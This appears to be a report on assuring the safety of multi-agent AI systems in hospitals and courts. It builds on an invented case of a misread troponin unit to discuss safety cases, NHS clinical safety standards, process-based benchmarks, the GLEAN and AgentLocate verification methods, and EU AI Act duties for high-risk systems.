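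The hazard is that the system presents a dangerous result as normal. Its causes include a poor scan, an agent that fills in missing units by guessing, and a summary that leaves out the original report. The diagnosis agent then ranks a heart attack low among the possible diagnoses, the planning agent recommends discharge, and the patient may die at home.

In a similar example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents order materials and book lorries for ten times the real demand. The factory's managers eventually notice the unusual activity, but the mistake in the hospital makes a sick patient look well, so there is nothing unusual to notice.

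Several barriers could stop the error, and the hospital needs evidence that each one works:

| Barrier | How it could fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software rejects results without a unit and converts the rest to ng/L | The results agent has already supplied the wrong unit | Tests with report formats from every laboratory that sends results |
| The software rejects values that the test can't measure | A misreading gives a plausible value | Planted errors of many sizes |
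| The checking agent compares the summary with the scan | It misreads the scan in the same way | The share of the results agent's real errors that it catches |
| The doctor compares the summary with the scan | The doctor is busy and the value looks normal | Planted errors during realistic simulated shifts |
| The hospital repeats the test in its own laboratory | The patient goes home first | Records of how often the repeat comes before discharge |

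If the hospital's test can't measure anything below 3 ng/L, the software would reject a value of 0.060. But if the results agent read 60 as 6, the value would be measurable and normal. The checking agent needs to be tested on errors the results agent actually makes, because artificial errors may be easier to spot. If both agents run on the same model, the hospital shouldn't count them as two independent barriers.

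Reid and colleagues recommend collecting such evidence in four stages. The hospital would start with simple simulations, then run the whole system on realistic records in an isolated environment. It would next run a small pilot with extra supervision, and then move to full use with monitoring. If the results at one stage contradict those from the stage before, the hospital should find out why before continuing.

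The guide also suggests multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, because simulations leave out some difficulties of real use. A rate of 0.2% and a factor of five would give 1%. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less realistic, but the guide gives no formula for choosing it, so the result still depends on judgement. Pilot results can also be misleading, because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear once it ends.

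### From hazards to a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, build safety cases from three elements. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes relevant facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the software rejects troponin results without a unit, and the evidence is that it rejected all 500 such reports in a test. The argument linking them might be that those reports covered every format the hospital receives. If another laboratory later changes its report format, the test result is still true but no longer supports the claim.

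The top levels of the invented hospital's safety case might look like this:

- Main claim: the system is acceptably safe for drafting recommendations about adults with chest pain in this emergency department, if a doctor signs off on each one.
  - Claim 1: the hospital has identified the important hazards. The evidence is its list of hazards and the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail.
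  - Claim 2: a misread unit leads to an unsafe discharge less often than a limit the hospital set before testing.
    - The software stops most unit errors. The evidence is the format tests and planted errors.
    - The checking agent catches most of the remaining errors. The evidence is its record on the results agent's real errors.
    - Doctors catch most of the errors that reach them. The evidence is the simulated shifts. This is the weakest link.
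  - Claim 3: the hospital has reduced every other hazard on its list to an acceptable level.
  - Claim 4: the tests match the department's patients, reports and working conditions.
  - Claim 5: the system in use is the one the hospital tested.

The argument is that the remaining risk is acceptable if the list of hazards is complete and each hazard is controlled in realistic conditions.

The doctor is the weakest barrier because the earlier ones have removed the obvious errors, and the errors that remain look normal. Doctors in a simulation may also be more alert than doctors at the end of a night shift. In Google's test of AMIE with real patients, some clinicians had no chance to read its output before the visit.

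The hospital could strengthen its safety case by relying less on the doctor's attention. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to control what agents can do, because they can't make agents reason perfectly. The software could block any recommendation to discharge a patient until the hospital's own laboratory has measured the patient's troponin.

Claim 5 is also hard to support because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a model's supplier may update it without notice. They add that developers often have no answers known to be correct to test against, and so argue that a system is no worse than current practice. That argument is reasonable only if somebody has measured current practice. A hospital that doesn't know how many heart attacks its doctors miss can't show that the system misses no more.

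### The NHS standards and the risk of a paper exercise

In England, health software must meet two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that adopt their products, and both groups must assess the risks, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. NHS England's procurement guidance, *Clinical Safety*, lists the evidence for DCB0129 as a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. Developers must also appoint a clinical safety officer, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains.

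This division of work suits the example because the developer can test how the results agent reads scans, but only the hospital knows which laboratories send them and how rushed its doctors are. DCB0160 also covers modified systems, so replacing the model behind one agent would probably require the hospital to reassess the risks.

NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly to account for AI and interconnected systems, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for comments.

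A common objection to safety cases is that they can rationalise a decision already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a British military aircraft and all 14 people on board over Afghanistan in 2006. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that preparing the document had become a paperwork exercise. A hospital that has already paid for a system and announced it would be under similar pressure to conclude that the system is safe.

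Defenders of safety cases usually reply that without one, the same assumptions would remain but be harder to find and challenge. Haddon-Cave himself recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party examine each case. Reid and colleagues want the people who try to break a system to be independent of its developers, who have deadlines to meet.

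This reply is convincing only if the review can still stop the project. The hospital should therefore set its limits before testing, write down which results would prevent deployment, and sign the contract only after the reviewer has finished.

### Testing the route as well as the answer

Suppose the misread troponin result belongs to a patient whose pain turns out to have a harmless cause. The recommendation to discharge is correct, so a test that grades only the final answer counts the run as a success, even though the same mistake could kill another patient.

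*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading a system's whole sequence of decisions on three criteria. Action appropriateness is whether the system takes sensible steps at the right time. Process safety is whether it avoids dangerous steps and omissions, such as recommending a drug without checking that the patient can take it. Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, referrals and costs.

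Good doctors may investigate the same patient differently, so expert panels would define a range of acceptable approaches. This would be expensive, and developers could still train a system to score well without making it more useful. However, few mistakes end in injury, and process tests reveal many of the others.

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) extends the idea to monitoring systems in use. It recommends recording near misses, failures to refer a case to a person, outdated recommendations that the system keeps repeating, and breakdowns in the handover to staff. It also proposes that a lack of short-term benefit to patients shouldn't count as failure if the process has improved. A hospital that accepts this needs a deadline for showing a benefit, because otherwise the lack of benefit could be excused indefinitely.

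### Checking steps against clinical guidelines

Experts can't grade every run by hand. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, describe GLEAN, a method for checking an agent's diagnosis automatically. For each step, a judge model receives a clinical guideline for the proposed diagnosis and answers yes or no to whether the step agrees with it. GLEAN takes the probability *s* that the model assigns to "yes" and converts it to log odds:

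log(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)).

This is positive if the step probably agrees with the guideline and negative if it probably doesn't. GLEAN adds up the steps, giving each one half the weight of the step after it. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 have log odds of 2.20, −0.85 and 1.39, and the weighted total is

0.25 × 2.20 + 0.5 × (−0.85) + 1.39 = 1.5.

A statistical model, fitted to 100 diagnoses with known answers, converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right. The full version combines three guidelines. If the result is still uncertain, the system applies another guideline and checks whether the steps fit competing diagnoses equally well.

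Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on past hospital records of three abdominal diseases. A single agent made the diagnoses, using one of two Qwen models. The AUROC for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones was 0.95 with the smaller model and 0.96 with the larger. Most of the benefit seems to come from the guidelines. In a simpler version that used one guideline, AUROC was 0.86 with the guideline's full text, 0.76 with a short summary and 0.63 without it.

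The scores can also help choose among several attempts. When GLEAN picked the best of 16 diagnoses for each patient, the larger model's accuracy rose from 58.9% to 78.3%. A method based on agreement among the attempts reached 70.0%.

Three clinicians reviewed 50 of the agent's runs and rated the scores' clinical usefulness at 4.12 out of 5 on average. These ratings don't show whether the scores helped the clinicians find more errors.

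A hospital using GLEAN would do better to accept diagnoses above a minimum probability than to accept a fixed share of them. In the more confident half of the pancreatitis diagnoses, 28% to 33% were wrong even after the extra checks. Fewer than half of all the pancreatitis diagnoses seem to have been right, so any rule that accepts half of them will accept some wrong ones. The hospital would also have to recalibrate GLEAN on its own cases, because the test set was built so that half of its diagnoses were right, and the hospital's proportion may differ.

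GLEAN depends on good guidelines, and its judge ran on the same model as the agent, so the two may miss the same errors. GLEAN might also miss the misread troponin. If it checked only the diagnosis agent, it would receive the misread value of 0.060 ng/L, and a guideline would support ranking a heart attack low. It needs the original laboratory report to have a chance of finding the error.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

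After a failure, investigators need to find where it began. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which correcting a single action would have turned failure into success. In the hospital example, this is the step where the results agent wrote the wrong unit.

The AgentLocate method uses a judge model to identify the agent and step at fault from the trace. Three other evaluators, running on the same model with different instructions, then review its answer and give their own, each with a confidence score. AgentLocate adds up the confidence scores for each candidate answer and selects the one with the highest total. The researchers use these results to train the judge further, and the trained judge then examines new failures alone.

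They tested it on failed runs of general tasks, such as estimating the earnings from collecting bottles. None of the tests concerned medical or legal work. With a small Qwen model that read each trace all at once, the results were:

| Test set | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces | 42 | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Longer traces | 24 | 62.5% | 16.7% |

The judge named the right agent in 38.1% of the shorter traces before the extra training and 69% after it, so the training helped considerably. But with only 42 runs, its true accuracy after training could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 81%. AgentLocate never found the right step in the longest 12 of the 24 long traces.

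Xia and colleagues state that AgentLocate named the right agent more often than every rival method on the longer traces, whichever model it used. Their own GPT-4o results contradict this. When reading whole traces, a simpler method was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 54.2% for AgentLocate.

On the shorter traces, the method's mistakes most often involved agents that verify other agents' work. The researchers suggest that it blames these agents because earlier mistakes first become visible there. In the hospital example, the method might blame the checking agent, and the hospital might replace that agent while the results agent went on misreading units.

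AgentLocate can therefore suggest where an investigation should start, but it can't establish who was at fault. A stronger test is to rerun the later agents several times, with and without a correction to the suspected step. If the corrected troponin value consistently changes the recommendation, the unit error was probably decisive.

### The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so a multi-agent design doesn't change it. The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists and a year later for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them:

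| Use | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment under EU medical device law | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a court research or apply the law, or similar use in arbitration | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluating the reliability of evidence for police or prosecutors | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
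| A law firm's research for its own clients | Usually not | – |

A system like L4M would therefore be high-risk if a European court used it to propose sentences, and so would an AI arbitrator whose awards bind the parties. FEAT is harder to classify because the list covers evaluating the reliability of evidence, while an opinion on the cause of death interprets evidence, which may not be the same thing.

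The Act exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. A tool that converts scanned court files into searchable text might qualify. A system that drafts the court's reasoning probably wouldn't, because the draft can influence the outcome. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

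Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company or body responsible for it, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, and document how the system works. The system must keep logs, be appropriately accurate and robust, and allow effective human supervision, including measures against automation bias. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before the system goes into use, then monitor the system and report serious incidents.

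The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to supervise it. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using most of the listed systems.

Much of a safety case could serve as evidence for these duties, but the Act doesn't require a safety case by name, and it sets no acceptable error rate for diagnoses or judgments. A doctor's sign-off doesn't remove medical software from the Act's high-risk category. In the US, by contrast, the exemption for clinical software depends partly on whether a professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

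### When the agents come from several suppliers

Suppose the invented hospital bought the results agent from one company and the diagnosis agent from another, and its own staff connected them. The first supplier could say its agent copied the number correctly and its instructions required the user to supply the unit. The second could say its agent received a normal value and responded properly. Both might be right if the fault was in the handover between the agents, which nobody had tested.

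Under the AI Act, an organisation can become the provider of a system by developing it and putting it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A hospital that assembles a high-risk system could therefore take on the provider's duties for the whole system. It is less certain whether these duties apply to software that a hospital builds only for its own patients. EU device law can exempt such software from outside assessment, and the requirement for that assessment is part of the test for high risk.

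An organisation also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A law firm that uses a general-purpose model to research its own cases usually stays outside these rules, but it could become the provider of a high-risk system if it adapted the model to draft decisions for arbitrators.

The provider needs its suppliers' help to assess their agents. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to provide the necessary information and technical access, with an exception for many free and open-source tools. If the hospital instead buys a finished system from a company that has combined the agents, that company is normally the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

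Who compensates an injured patient depends on national negligence law, the contracts and product liability rather than on these rules. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. A patient may be able to claim against the maker of a defective agent as well as the maker of the complete system. A law firm remains responsible to its client and the court for what it files, and can recover money from a supplier only if the contract or general law allows it.

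The hospital's contracts should cover the connections between agents as well as the agents themselves. Each laboratory value should carry its unit and a link to the original report. Suppliers should give notice before they change a model, keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one, and give investigators access to the traces. One named organisation should be responsible for testing the complete system.
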